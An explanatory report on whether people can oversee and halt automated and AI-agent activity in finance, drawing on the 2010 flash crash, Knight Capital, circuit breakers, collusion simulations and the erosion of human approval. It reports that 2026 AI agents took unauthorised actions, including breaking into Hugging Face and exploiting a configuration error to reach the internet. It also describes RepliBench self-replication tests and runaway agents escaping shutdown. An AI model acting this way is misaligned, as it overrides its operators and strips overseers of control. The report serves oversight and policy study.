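Firms could check how good their approvals are, but many don't monitor AI systems closely once they are running. DIGIT reports that 94% of the British firms in the full survey had AI policies or standards, but only about half did ongoing monitoring, and a similar share did periodic reviews. In the Cloud Security Alliance's survey, 20% of respondents knew of an AI-related security incident at their organisation and another 21% weren't sure whether there had been one.

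Measuring transactions would give better evidence than counting firms. Supervisors could ask each large bank what share of its payments and trades, by value, went ahead without a person approving each one, and how often reviewers overruled an agent. They could publish how well reviewers caught errors planted to test them, or ask a bank to run an important service for a day without its main AI supplier. The FCA has taken one step in this direction. Legal 500 reports that the FCA's rules on reporting major incidents will extend to serious AI failures and near-misses, which would include cases where a reviewer stopped an agent just in time.

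## Can people stop automated economic activity in time?

A person needs at least a few seconds to approve a trade, and much longer to work out why a program is going wrong. Even before AI agents existed, trading programs were too fast for people to do either in time. Regulators investigated two American cases in detail. In the flash crash of 2010, software at an exchange halted the main fall before any person did. In 2012, the broker Knight Capital took 45 minutes to stop its own program.

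### Thirteen minutes in May 2010

Investors' worries about European government debt were already pushing down US share prices on 6 May 2010. The S&P 500 index of large companies was down 4.35% by 2:40 p.m. and 8.58% a few minutes later, according to the SEC (2010), which regulates US share markets. The steepest part of the fall began in the E-mini, a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 and was then worth about $50,000.

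The CFTC and SEC, which regulate futures and shares, reconstruct the afternoon in their official report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) quotes the report's timeline, and FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* quotes the report's account of the seconds before the pause.

| Time (p.m.) | What happened |
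|---|---|
| 2:32 | A mutual fund company starts a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion |
| 2:41–2:44 | The program, high-frequency traders and others push the E-mini down about 3% |
| 2:45:13–2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade over 27,000 contracts but add only about 200 to their holdings, because they are reselling to one another |
| 2:45:28 | Standing orders to buy are below 1% of their level at the start of the day, and the exchange pauses trading for five seconds |
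| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price steadies and then rises |
| 3:08 | The E-mini is nearly back to where it was before the fall |

The fund company wanted to protect shares it already owned. Its program aimed to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, at any price. It would sell 4,500 contracts after a minute in which 50,000 traded, and 9,000 after a minute in which 100,000 traded. Heavier trading therefore made the program sell faster, whether the trading came from real buyers or from fast traders passing the same contracts around.

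The pause came from an automatic rule at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME). The CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) explain that the exchange's software checks stop-loss orders, standing instructions to sell if the price falls to a set level. If these orders would move the E-mini's price by more than six points, about half a percent, trading stops briefly so that buyers can return. The fund company presumably could have switched its program off, but it kept selling until about 2:51, after the price had begun to recover.

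Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse by taking the last orders to buy ahead of slower traders. They recommend more short pauses, each followed by a coordinated reopening in which traders don't have to race one another. There is good evidence for this from 2010, when the price turned within seconds of a pause. But although a pause can fix a temporary shortage of buyers, it can't do much about a fall caused by bad news. The same software also paused the E-mini several times in the autumn of 2008, when share prices went on falling for months.

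It also covered only one contract, the E-mini. Individual shares kept falling after the E-mini began to recover, and between 2:40 and 3:00 investors made over 20,000 trades at prices 60% or more away from those at 2:40, including some at one cent a share.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight had changed part of its order-sending system in 2005, which broke a function it no longer meant to use but had left in place. According to the SEC (2013), Knight installed new code incorrectly in late July 2012. When the market opened on 1 August, some customers' orders set off the broken function. The system could no longer detect when it had filled an order, so it kept sending more. While trying to fill 212 customer orders, it sent over 4 million orders, about 1,500 a second.

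Knight lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes, or just over $10 million a minute. It might have avoided the loss entirely if staff had acted on the 97 automatic emails that another of its systems sent them before the market opened. The emails mentioned the error, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts. According to Quimbee's summary of the case, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, orders kept going out while technology staff looked for the fault. Knight's risk-monitoring software wasn't connected to the system that sent the orders, so it couldn't halt them when the firm passed its own limits.

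Knight could stop its program, but it could undo the trades only at a cost it could barely bear. When the orders stopped, Knight held about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 companies and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in 74 others, according to the SEC's order, as quoted by Courthouse News. The loss came to about 7% of these positions combined.

### The rules that followed

Regulators responded to the flash crash mainly by extending automatic pauses to more of the market. From June 2010, exchanges paused trading in any S&P 500 share whose price moved 10% within five minutes, and in September the SEC added more shares and some funds, according to its *Investor Bulletin* (2011). In May 2012 it approved a stricter system, described in another SEC *Investor Bulletin*.

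The mechanism the SEC named "limit up-limit down" blocks trades outside a price band that moves with the share's recent price. For an S&P 500 share, the band is normally 5% above and below the average price over the previous five minutes. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes.

The SEC also tightened the market-wide circuit breakers. These dated from 1988 and, according to the SEC's proposal for the change, had stopped trading on only one day, in 1997. Now a one-day fall of 7% or 13% in the S&P 500 halts all US share trading for 15 minutes if it happens before 3:25 p.m., and a fall of 20% ends trading for the day. Under these rules, the 8.58% fall in 2010 would have triggered a 15-minute halt, unless the limits on individual shares had slowed it first. The new circuit breakers halted trading on four days in March 2020, at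 the start of the pandemic.

Since 2010 the SEC had required brokers to control the risks of the orders they send to exchanges, and Knight was the first firm it punished for breaking this rule. Knight paid a $12 million penalty, less than 3% of what the mistake had already cost it. In March 2013 the SEC proposed new standards for the computer systems that markets depend on, but WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* points out that they would not apply to all brokers.

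### What each control misses

| Control | What it does | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Order limit | Rejects an order that is too large or takes the firm past its total limit | Many small orders, if nothing adds them up |
| Kill switch | Halts all of one firm's orders | Positions the firm already holds, and other firms' orders |
| Single-share pause | Stops trading in a share whose price moves too far | Losses while prices are steady |
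| Market-wide circuit breaker | Stops trading in all shares | Falls below the threshold, and markets outside the rule |
| Cancelled trades | Reverses trades at absurd prices | Trades just inside the threshold, and later trades that relied on the cancelled ones |

All of these controls act on orders and prices, so they work on an AI agent that nobody understands just as they do on a simple program. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect this. But an agent that learns from experience might learn where the limits are and trade just inside them.

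Controls that protect one firm can make things worse for others. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* describes how firms' own safety thresholds made them withdraw from trading as prices fell, which left the market with fewer buyers. A kill switch for AI agents could have the same effect. If a market had equal numbers of buy and sell orders, and agents placed 60% of the buy orders and 40% of the sell orders, switching them all off would leave three sell orders for every two buy orders.

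Pausing trading on one exchange may also send orders to others. On 6 May 2010, the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in some shares while other exchanges carried on as normal. According to the CFTC and SEC's preliminary report, some people thought this sent sellers to exchanges with fewer buyers and pushed prices down further, while others thought it attracted buyers and softened the fall.

Cancelling trades afterwards is the roughest of these tools. After the crash, exchanges cancelled trades at prices at least 60% above or below those at 2:40. Suppose a share was priced at $40 at 2:40, and a trader bought it for $15 during the crash and sold it for $38 a few minutes later. The exchange cancels the purchase, because $15 is 62.5% below $40, but lets the sale stand. The trader now has to buy the share again for about $40 to deliver it, and loses $2 instead of making $23. A trader who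 had paid $17, which is 57.5% below $40, would have kept the whole $21 profit.

Markets that rarely or never close are harder to protect because people don't get a night or a weekend to find the fault, check who owes what and arrange loans. E-mini futures trade for most of the night, and CME Group's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists separate limits for those hours. The price can't move more than 7% either way, and a move of more than 3.5% within an hour pauses trading for two minutes. The US price bands for individual shares apply only from 9:30 a.m. to 4 p.m.

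Bitcoin trades at every hour on exchanges in many countries, and no authority can order all of them to pause. An exchange that paused on its own would mostly send its customers to competitors. If AI agents caused a Bitcoin crash early on a Sunday morning, each owner could still switch off their own agent if someone was awake to do it.

### Run or stay

Switching off one faulty program doesn't help much if many programs are working properly and all sell. Danielsson and Uthemann (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, argue that AI would make this kind of crisis much faster. They write that financial firms pursue profit on perhaps 999 days out of 1,000 and care about survival on the other day. On that day, each firm has to choose whether to stay or to run, which means selling risky assets and calling in loans.

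Suppose a fund would lose $50 million by staying through a crisis, but only $5 million by selling if no crisis followed. If selling in time costs it nothing in a crisis, and p is the chance of a crisis, it should run when

p × 50 > (1 − p) × 5, which means p > 9%

A fund that puts the chance at 6% would stay invested. But if it expects other funds to sell, it might raise its estimate to 15% and sell too. The first fund to sell gets the best price, so waiting for more information is expensive.

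People face the same choice but take longer to make it. Danielsson and Uthemann think AI could compress a crisis that once took days or weeks into minutes or hours. That would leave no time for informal rescues like the one in 1907, when the banker J. P. Morgan persuaded other Wall Street banks to help contain a panic. If the head of the US central bank phoned the banks today, their AI systems could have sold everything before anyone answered.

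AI could also calm a market. If the systems assess a shock as minor, they will buy what others are selling, and the fall will end sooner. Danielsson and Uthemann therefore expect small swings to become less common and extreme ones more common. They also expect AI to be least reliable in a crisis. A typical rich country has a systemic financial crisis in one year out of 43, so there are few examples to learn from, and each crisis differs from the last. Firms that use the same data and similar models may also make the same mistake at the same time.

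Danielsson and Uthemann argue this carefully, but they haven't measured it. They say that no notable crisis of this kind had happened yet, and they rely on comparisons with older trading programs, including those involved in the crash of 1987. A crisis would move as fast as they describe only if firms let AI sell without a person's approval. Where a person still has to approve each trade, as at the large trading firms that don't let AI decide trades on its own, a rescue arranged by telephone is still possible.

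Danielsson and Uthemann doubt that kill switches would work in most such crises. Turning off an important AI system could leave trades half finished, and nobody can be sure how the other systems would react. This objection is weaker against a halt that applies to everyone, which they accept is a well-established tool. They prefer central bank support that starts automatically. If a central bank promised to buy a bond once its price had fallen 10%, no program could gain by betting on a fall of 20%. But firms might take more risks if they knew that help would come.

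### Higher profits without an agreement

Trading programs can also harm a market without causing a crash. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulated a market in which several programs learned to trade by trial and error. The programs ended up making more money than they would have in open competition, although they couldn't communicate and nobody had told them to cooperate.

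The programs have accurate information about what an asset is worth, but buying it pushes up its price. Suppose the asset is worth $112, the price is $100, and every 1,000 shares bought add $1 to the price. If two traders compete, each does best by buying 4,000 shares. The price rises to $108, and each makes $16,000. If each buys only 3,000, the price rises to $106 and each makes $18,000. The price that other people in the market see is then $6 below the asset's true value instead of $4.

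Holding back is hard to sustain because each trader can gain by cheating. If one buys 4,500 shares while the other keeps to 3,000, the first makes $20,250 and the second makes $13,500. People who fix prices usually have to talk to one another to prevent such cheating.

The simulated market also contains traders who buy and sell at random, investors who respond to the price but don't know the asset's value, and a market maker who sets the price. The programs use Q-learning, a simple method that keeps a running score of how well each action has worked in each situation. They mostly choose the action with the best score and sometimes try another. In this experiment, they kept only the previous period's price and asset value in memory.

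Dou and colleagues found that the programs could reach high profits in two ways. When there was little random trading and prices responded weakly to the asset's true value, the programs learned to punish cheating. They limited their trading as long as the price stayed near the expected level. If the price moved far from that level, which suggested that one program had bought too much, they all traded aggressively for a while and all their profits fell. In the example above, a program that cheated would gain $2,250 once and then lose $2,000 in every period of punishment.

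With a lot of random trading, the programs couldn't distinguish cheating from chance, so punishment didn't work. They still made high profits because of a flaw in how they learned. Aggressive trading has very uneven results, so a program that got bad results from it dropped the strategy without enough trials to show that it was good on average. A program that got good results kept using it until the luck evened out or it had a bad loss. Cautious strategies therefore survived, and all the programs did well because all of them were cautious. Dou and colleagues call this "artificial stupidity". Goldstein told Fortune (2025) that in both cases the programs settle into trading less aggressively, which benefits them in the long run.

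These profits came at other investors' expense. The market became less liquid, meaning it was harder to trade without moving the price, and prices contained less information. A circuit breaker wouldn't help, because it halts trading after sudden price moves, and cautious trading doesn't cause them. Investigators would find no messages between the firms, and each firm could truthfully say that it had only told its program to make money.

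Aaron Brown (2025), in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to calling this collusion, because colluding means having a secret agreement and Dou and colleagues say there isn't one. The distinction matters in court, where the law may require an agreement, but it matters less for control, because investors face the same worse prices whatever the behaviour is called.

A more serious doubt is whether real programs would do this. Dou and colleagues describe their study as qualitative and a proof of concept. All their programs used the same algorithm with the same settings, which made cooperation easier. The researchers argue that real firms often build on similar models, and that no firm would gain by switching to a better algorithm because its competitors would follow and everyone's profits would shrink. But a firm that expected to stay ahead for a year might switch anyway.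 Today's AI agents are also much more complex than these programs and might cooperate more or less. Dou and colleagues say that, as of July 2025, the *American Economic Review* had asked for revisions to the paper.

### Testing AI fund managers

Project Logos, a BIS project with Germany's central bank as a partner, should provide evidence about newer systems. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026), the project's page from June, describes a simulated market whose agents run on large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Researchers will compare these agents with managers that follow fixed rules, and study how the agents interpret information, divide up their money and respond to limits. They want to know what makes the agents' decisions more or less alike.

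This matters because independent decisions largely cancel out and similar ones add up. Suppose 100 funds each typically buy or sell $10 million of a share in a day. If they decide independently, the typical difference between all their purchases and sales is $100 million. If the correlation between any two funds' trades is ρ, the typical difference is

$10 million × √(100 + 100 × 99 × ρ)

With a correlation of 0.5, that comes to about $711 million. The agents would act no faster than before and follow instructions just as well, but they would move the price much more.

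The project had just begun in June, and its page gives no results. Even good results will have limits, because agents in a simulation can't lose real money and the project concerns how funds divide their investments, not trading within fractions of a second. It could still give supervisors an early warning if it showed that agents from different firms make the same choices.

In her June speech, *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026) asked whether markets need guardrails "analogous to circuit breakers or kill switches", as quoted by the law firm Burges Salmon. These would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. According to FStech's *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach*, she said that supervisors now have to ask whether the financial system can observe and contain what agents do, as well as whether each firm uses its models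 well.

Exchanges already have most of what they would need to halt trading for everyone. To halt only AI trading, they would need to know which orders came from AI and, if a supplier had released a faulty update to a model, which firms used it. Firms would have to label their orders, and decide how to label an order that an AI agent suggested and a person approved. With accurate labels, a halt limited to AI would do less damage than a full one, but with wrong labels it might stop buyers while sellers kept trading.

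Firms would also need a way to keep working while their AI was off. Seers (2026) reports that the Bank of England is considering "enhanced recovery" for core systems, in which one bank could take over another's basic functions during a disruption. That would make a kill switch much easier to use, since customers could still get paid. The arrangement wouldn't work if both banks depended on the same faulty model.

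### Could people shut down one runaway agent?

At Knight and in the flash crash, every trading program involved had an owner, and the difficulty was stopping them fast enough. A runaway agent that paid for its own server would probably do damage much more slowly, but it would be hard to find, and people would then have to find all its copies faster than new ones started. Freezing its stablecoins would help only once someone knew which wallets it used.

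In 2025, the UK government's AI Security Institute released RepliBench, a set of tests of whether AI agents could copy themselves. The tests cover four parts of the task: getting money and computing power, copying a model's weights out of the computers that hold them, starting the model on other computers, and keeping it there for a long time. The strongest of the five models tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of 20 groups of tasks, and on 9 of 20 in their hardest versions. Models could rent cloud computers and write programs that spread themselves, but they had trouble with identity checks and with setting up copies that lasted.

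The scores count a task as a success if the model manages it at least once in ten attempts. A model that succeeds with probability q on each independent attempt therefore scores

1 − (1 − q)¹⁰

If q, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is only 7%, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 52%. Failed attempts have no consequences in a test. Outside a test, a failed attempt to break into a computer or pass an identity check might alert someone, which could prevent further attempts.

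The institute reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 that success rates in its replication tests had risen from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. It still thought models were unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions, because the tests took place in simplified, controlled settings. Models have improved a good deal since then, so the results probably understate what current systems can do. The tests also did not measure how often an agent would try to copy itself without instructions.

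AI agents took unauthorised actions in several incidents in 2026, but it isn't clear whether any of the agents obtained money. An agent with money could rent a computer that its developer doesn't control.

A shutdown exercise would give better evidence than the tests or the incidents. Researchers could give a harmless agent a small budget and let it run on several companies' servers, with a hidden off switch in case the exercise went wrong. Hosting companies, a stablecoin issuer and the police would then have to find and stop every copy without being told where they were.

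## Would competition remove human approval step by step?

A kill switch is useful only if somebody notices in time that a system needs stopping. People who approve an AI agent's proposals are well placed to notice, but they are slow and expensive. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to remove these reviewers gradually, while supervisors expect liability to keep them wherever a mistake would be serious. Dividing the shift from taking AI's advice to depending on AI into stages, and looking for signs of each, helps show which is happening.

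### Six stages

| Stage | Sign to look for | Seen in late 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. AI recommends | A person makes every decision | Yes, the most common use of agents in British finance |
| 2. AI acts below a threshold | A written limit below which nobody approves | Yes, nearly half of the British firms that answered questions about agents let them act within fixed rules |
| 3. People check samples afterwards | Staff see finished actions instead of proposals | Partly in coding, with little sign of it in payments |
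| 4. Agents deal with agents | Nobody approves either side of a transaction | In share trading between older programs, and in small blockchain payments |
| 5. No staff could do the work by hand | The firm fails a drill without the system | In high-frequency trading; for AI agents, only drills could show it |
| 6. Stopping costs more than continuing | A firm knows of a serious fault and keeps the system running | No known case with AI agents in finance |

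The FCA's July 2026 Mills Review describes a similar progression through five human roles: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An observer watches the results while AI acts within limits set in advance, which roughly matches the third stage. The last three stages, which go beyond the Review's scale, depend on other firms, staff skills and customers' needs, so a firm can reach them without changing its own agent's permissions.

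Firms need not pass through the stages in order. High-frequency trading reached the fourth and fifth long before AI agents existed, because its programs trade with one another at speeds no person could match. It has not reached the sixth, because the programs' owners can still switch them off and accept the loss of income. The Mills Review points out that adding AI to a process that was already automatic, such as assessing loan applications, changes little about what people do. A firm could therefore adopt a lot of AI without moving to a later stage.

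Some customers are entering the second stage too. The Review reports that two American investment platforms, Robinhood and Public, let customers connect their own agents, which trade on criteria the customer has set. When such an agent trades with a trading firm's program, no person approves either side of the trade. So the second stage can lead to the fourth without any further decision by the platform.

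### What approval costs

Suppose a firm makes 10,000 payments a day and a reviewer needs two minutes for each. Reviewing them all takes 333 hours, so the firm needs about 42 reviewers working eight-hour days. If it reviews only the largest 2%, the 200 payments take 6 hours and 40 minutes, and one reviewer is enough. At £40,000 a year per reviewer, the firm saves about £1.6 million a year.

Whether that saving is worthwhile depends on what the reviewers would have caught. A reviewer who works 250 days a year checks 60,000 payments, so each check costs about 67p. If a wrong payment is a total loss, checking a payment is worthwhile when

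amount × error rate × share of errors caught > cost of a check

If a check costs 67p, one payment in 1,000 is wrong and reviewers catch 80% of the errors, checking is worth the cost only for payments above roughly £830. If the agent improves until one payment in 10,000 is wrong, that threshold rises to about £8,300. Competition would therefore push the threshold up as agents improved, but would not necessarily end human checks. Even with the better agent, a 67p check on a £2 million transfer prevents an average loss of £160. The Mills Review predicts a similar pattern, with firms automating routine, reversible work first and keeping human approval for cases such as disputed transactions and possible fraud.

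The threshold also affects which errors people can see. Suppose the 200 largest payments average £50,000 and the other 9,800 average £500. The reviewer sees two-thirds of the money but only one payment in fifty. If a software update raises the error rate among the small payments from 0.1% to 5%, the firm will send 490 wrong payments a day, worth £245,000, and none of them will appear in the reviewer's queue.

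Checking 200 of the small payments at random each day would take one more reviewer and turn up about ten of those errors on the first day. A fault affecting one payment in 1,000 would turn up only about once a week. If people check afterwards, as at the third stage, the money will already have gone.

When volume grows tenfold, reviewing every payment takes 3,333 hours a day and 417 reviewers. Reviewing only the largest 2% still means checking 2,000 payments a day, which takes nearly 67 hours and requires nine people. A firm that keeps its single reviewer can still say that a person approves its large payments, whether it allows about 14 seconds for each one or raises the threshold so that the reviewer sees only the largest 0.2%.

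If the number of payments grew because agents split their purchases into smaller amounts, fewer payments would reach a review threshold set in pounds, and the reviewer would check less of the firm's spending.

A firm that reviewed every payment would spend 67p per payment, while a competitor with one reviewer would spend less than 2p. A careful customer might accept the difference on a £500 payment, where it is about 0.13%, but almost nobody would accept it on a payment of a few pounds. Supervisors could test how strong this pressure is by comparing how much firms review with how quickly they gain or lose customers.

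### How well people check

Approval can also weaken while the reviewers are still there, because people tend to trust a machine that is usually right. This is known as automation bias. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a study of AI systems that look for security flaws, draws on earlier research to distinguish two kinds of error: following wrong advice and missing a problem that the machine did not flag. Reviewers risk the first kind when they approve an agent's proposals and the second when they wait for alerts.

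*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) collects examples of how people in several professions respond to automated advice. In 1999 aviation research by Skitka and colleagues, people followed automated recommendations they would not have made themselves and cross-checked less when the automation was present. Dermatologists became less accurate when an AI showed them a wrong answer. Judges in Kentucky adjusted their decisions to a risk-scoring tool but later drifted back towards their old habits, so people do not always defer to a machine more over time.

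People may also let an AI's mistakes through because objecting takes more work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra work, or if they had a favourable view of AI. A bank that lets staff approve a payment with one click but asks for a written explanation of every refusal should likewise expect them to refuse fewer bad payments.

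But *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that automation bias was much weaker or absent when experts did work from their own jobs. It found the bias in nine of the studies it collected and no bias in four. Five of the nine recruited people through Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, where workers try to finish as many tasks as they can. These workers had no stake in the questions, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. A payments clerk resembles the experts more than the online workers, unless the employer judges the clerk by the number of payments cleared.

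It is also uncertain whether hurried reviewers defer to AI more. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' use of AI, notes that earlier studies of time pressure had conflicting results and that its effect may depend on the task. A reviewer with 14 seconds per payment might not trust the agent any more than before, but would hardly have time to compare an invoice with a delivery note.

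*Trusting the Tool* mentions one remedy, making people decide before they see the AI's recommendation. A bank could do this for a sample of payments and count how often reviewers abandoned a correct decision after seeing a wrong recommendation. Explaining each recommendation is less reliable. Explanations reduce over-reliance when checking an answer is easier than working it out, as with an invoice, but can increase it otherwise. For example, an explanation of why a borrower is likely to repay might persuade a reviewer without helping them check the prediction.

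### What users of a coding agent approve

AI agents are further along in programming than in finance. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, can ask for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. That rate alone proves little, since most commands are harmless. The same users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, so they object much more often when they can judge a whole piece of work.

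Many users have turned off some or all of the requests. In 25% of interactive sessions, the agent starts in a mode that skips them. Among users, 62% have at some point chosen that mode or told the program not to ask again about a kind of command. Nearly half of command-line users have set rules that approve some commands in advance, and most of these rules are broad enough to allow almost anything.

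Anthropic also tested how well people catch dangerous commands. It paid 1,053 professional testers to work on a coding task and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands, however long the session lasted. In the example above, if payment reviewers caught 13.6% of errors instead of 80%, checks would be worthwhile only for payments over about £4,900, rather than £830.

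These figures from coding are a poor forecast for banks. Programmers can often restore an earlier version of their work, while a bank may never recover a settled payment. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than a clerk whose employer would lose the money. Anthropic also sells the agent and gains if people let it run longer.

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made the automated check the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans. In October, it announced that it would do the same in most of its Claude apps. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* says that human review "becomes the bottleneck" when sessions last for hours or run in parallel. Anthropic reports that business users of the automated check deliver about 25% more code changes, although the people who choose it may already be more productive. One customer, Gusto,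 adopted it because engineers had tired of approval requests and were skipping the checks altogether.

This is the kind of competitive pressure Kulveit and colleagues describe, but the automated check also caught more dangerous commands than the people did. Removing a human approval can therefore make a system safer, at least against mistakes the check detects. The check still missed 11% of the dangerous commands in the experiment, and Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves. A firm that relied on it would also depend on one supplier for both the agent and the check.

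Users who stop approving each step may still supervise the agent. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice*, a summary of an Anthropic study from February 2026, reports that new users automatically approve everything in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have replaced routine approval with watching and stepping in. A programmer can do that with one agent on a screen, but nobody can supervise 10,000 payments a day this way.

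### Managers and customers who want to be asked

In a bank, the manager who agrees to drop approvals is still accountable for what the agent does afterwards. None of the firms that contributed to the Mills Review wanted to change this principle, though many were working out how to comply as they automated more. The Review says that having a person "in the loop" will not be enough, and that a firm will need to specify what that person sees, when they can intervene and how it records their objections.

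Liability works best against large losses that someone can trace to a decision. It is weaker against thousands of small errors below a threshold, because few customers would pursue a £5 loss and no single error would attract a regulator's attention.

Customers may resist too. Yonder Consulting surveyed 5,026 UK adults for the Mills Review in April 2026 and described three kinds of AI for managing money.

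| What the AI would do | Would probably or definitely use it |
|---|---|
| Review accounts and make recommendations | 36% |
| Take actions, asking permission each time | 30% |
| Act on its own towards goals set in advance | 20% |

About two-thirds were highly concerned about a lack of protection if something went wrong. When Yonder asked what would make people more willing to use AI in financial services, 32% chose clear protections and 24% said that nothing would persuade them.

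This gives banks a commercial reason to keep asking permission, but a firm doesn't need most adults as customers to compete. It could build a large business on one adult in five, and among people who already use AI, the figure for the autonomous version is 28%. Attitudes may also change with use. One focus group member expected to become more accustomed to AI and said, "I can open it up to do more things for me."

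Some of the demand for human approval may be weaker than it looks. Only 40% of adults knew they would have no formal route to compensation if a general-purpose AI service gave them bad financial advice. People who wrongly believe they are protected have less reason to insist on approving each step. People who want an agent to ask for approval may still approve its requests without reading them, as many of Anthropic's testers did.

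### Two companies that stopped

In 2026, AI developers provided a more direct test of whether firms in close competition will stop something valuable. OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. The pause covered its latest models intended for release, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says that a larger training run remained on hold until 28 August. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller-scale training continued.

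Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks after incidents involving its agents, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says that most of this training had resumed by the end of August, but that some environments had to wait for people to review them by hand.

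OpenAI paused training again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The pause lasted 11 days (The Tribune, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*), and training resumed on 1 October (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026).

OpenAI wrote in August that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". The pauses therefore count against the claim that competition makes stopping impossible. But stopping a training run is easier than stopping a service, because nobody yet depends on a half-trained model. A bank that halted its payment agents for 11 days would leave its customers unable to pay their bills. OpenAI and Anthropic also paused at around the same time, so each lost less ground to the other than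 if it had stopped alone.

Some of the cost continues after training resumes. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. A less careful competitor could use that computing power for training instead.

The monitoring follows a rule that banks could copy. When the system raises its most serious kind of alert, staff have 30 minutes to show that the alert is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Anyone who wants to continue must therefore show that the activity is safe, which gives a reviewer under pressure a good reason to stop it.

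### Which steps a firm can reverse

At the first three stages, a firm can go back by changing its own settings and hiring people. To restore full review in the payments example, the firm would have to find and train 41 reviewers, which might take months, but it would not need any other firm to agree. It could withdraw the agent's authority much sooner, although that would not recover money already sent.

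A buyer would find it harder to leave the fourth stage on its own. If suppliers' agents make offers that expire within a second, a buyer that requires a person's approval will lose those offers. It can still insist on human approval for large contracts, because the other side will usually wait. For small ones, it would need its trading partners to slow down too, or a marketplace whose rules gave everyone more time to reply.

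Reversing the fifth stage could take years, because new staff would have to learn work that nobody in the firm still did. Preventing it would take much less work. If staff handled 1% of the firm's payments without the agent, or 100 a day, at ten minutes each, they would spend about 17 hours a day on them, which is the work of about two people. The firm would keep a small group with current skills and could compare their error rate with the agent's.

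At the sixth stage, the firm could stop but has a financial reason not to. A firm that discovers a fault will keep the system running if

cost of stopping > probability of damage × the firm's share of the damage

Suppose stopping costs £20 million, and the fault has a 5% chance of causing £600 million of damage, half of it to the firm and half to customers and other banks. The expected damage is £30 million, so society would gain if the firm stopped. But the firm expects to bear only £15 million, so it continues. If it were liable for all the damage, it would stop. It would also stop if a backup reduced the cost of stopping to £10 million. The Bank of England is considering one such backup, in which another bank could take over a bank's basic services.

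### Where one firm's restraint would fail

A bank has reason to keep checking its largest transfers even without a common rule, because the checks save it at least as much money as they cost. Rules matter more when a firm pays for checks that mostly benefit others. Examples are checks for faults that would mainly hurt other banks, and checks on low-value payments where customers can see the price but not the quality of the checking.

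AI developers have already faced this problem. In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause training if its models became too capable for it to control, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Its reasoning concerned what would happen if one developer paused alone. It did pause some training that summer, but repeated its call for the whole industry to pace development.

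Both companies could hold back for a few weeks without a common rule. But a bank that kept 42 reviewers while each competitor kept one would have to pay 41 extra salaries every year. Bank supervisors could instead require every bank to check a random sample of its small payments. At the volumes in the example, each bank would need about one extra reviewer, and none would lose customers to competitors that skipped the checks.
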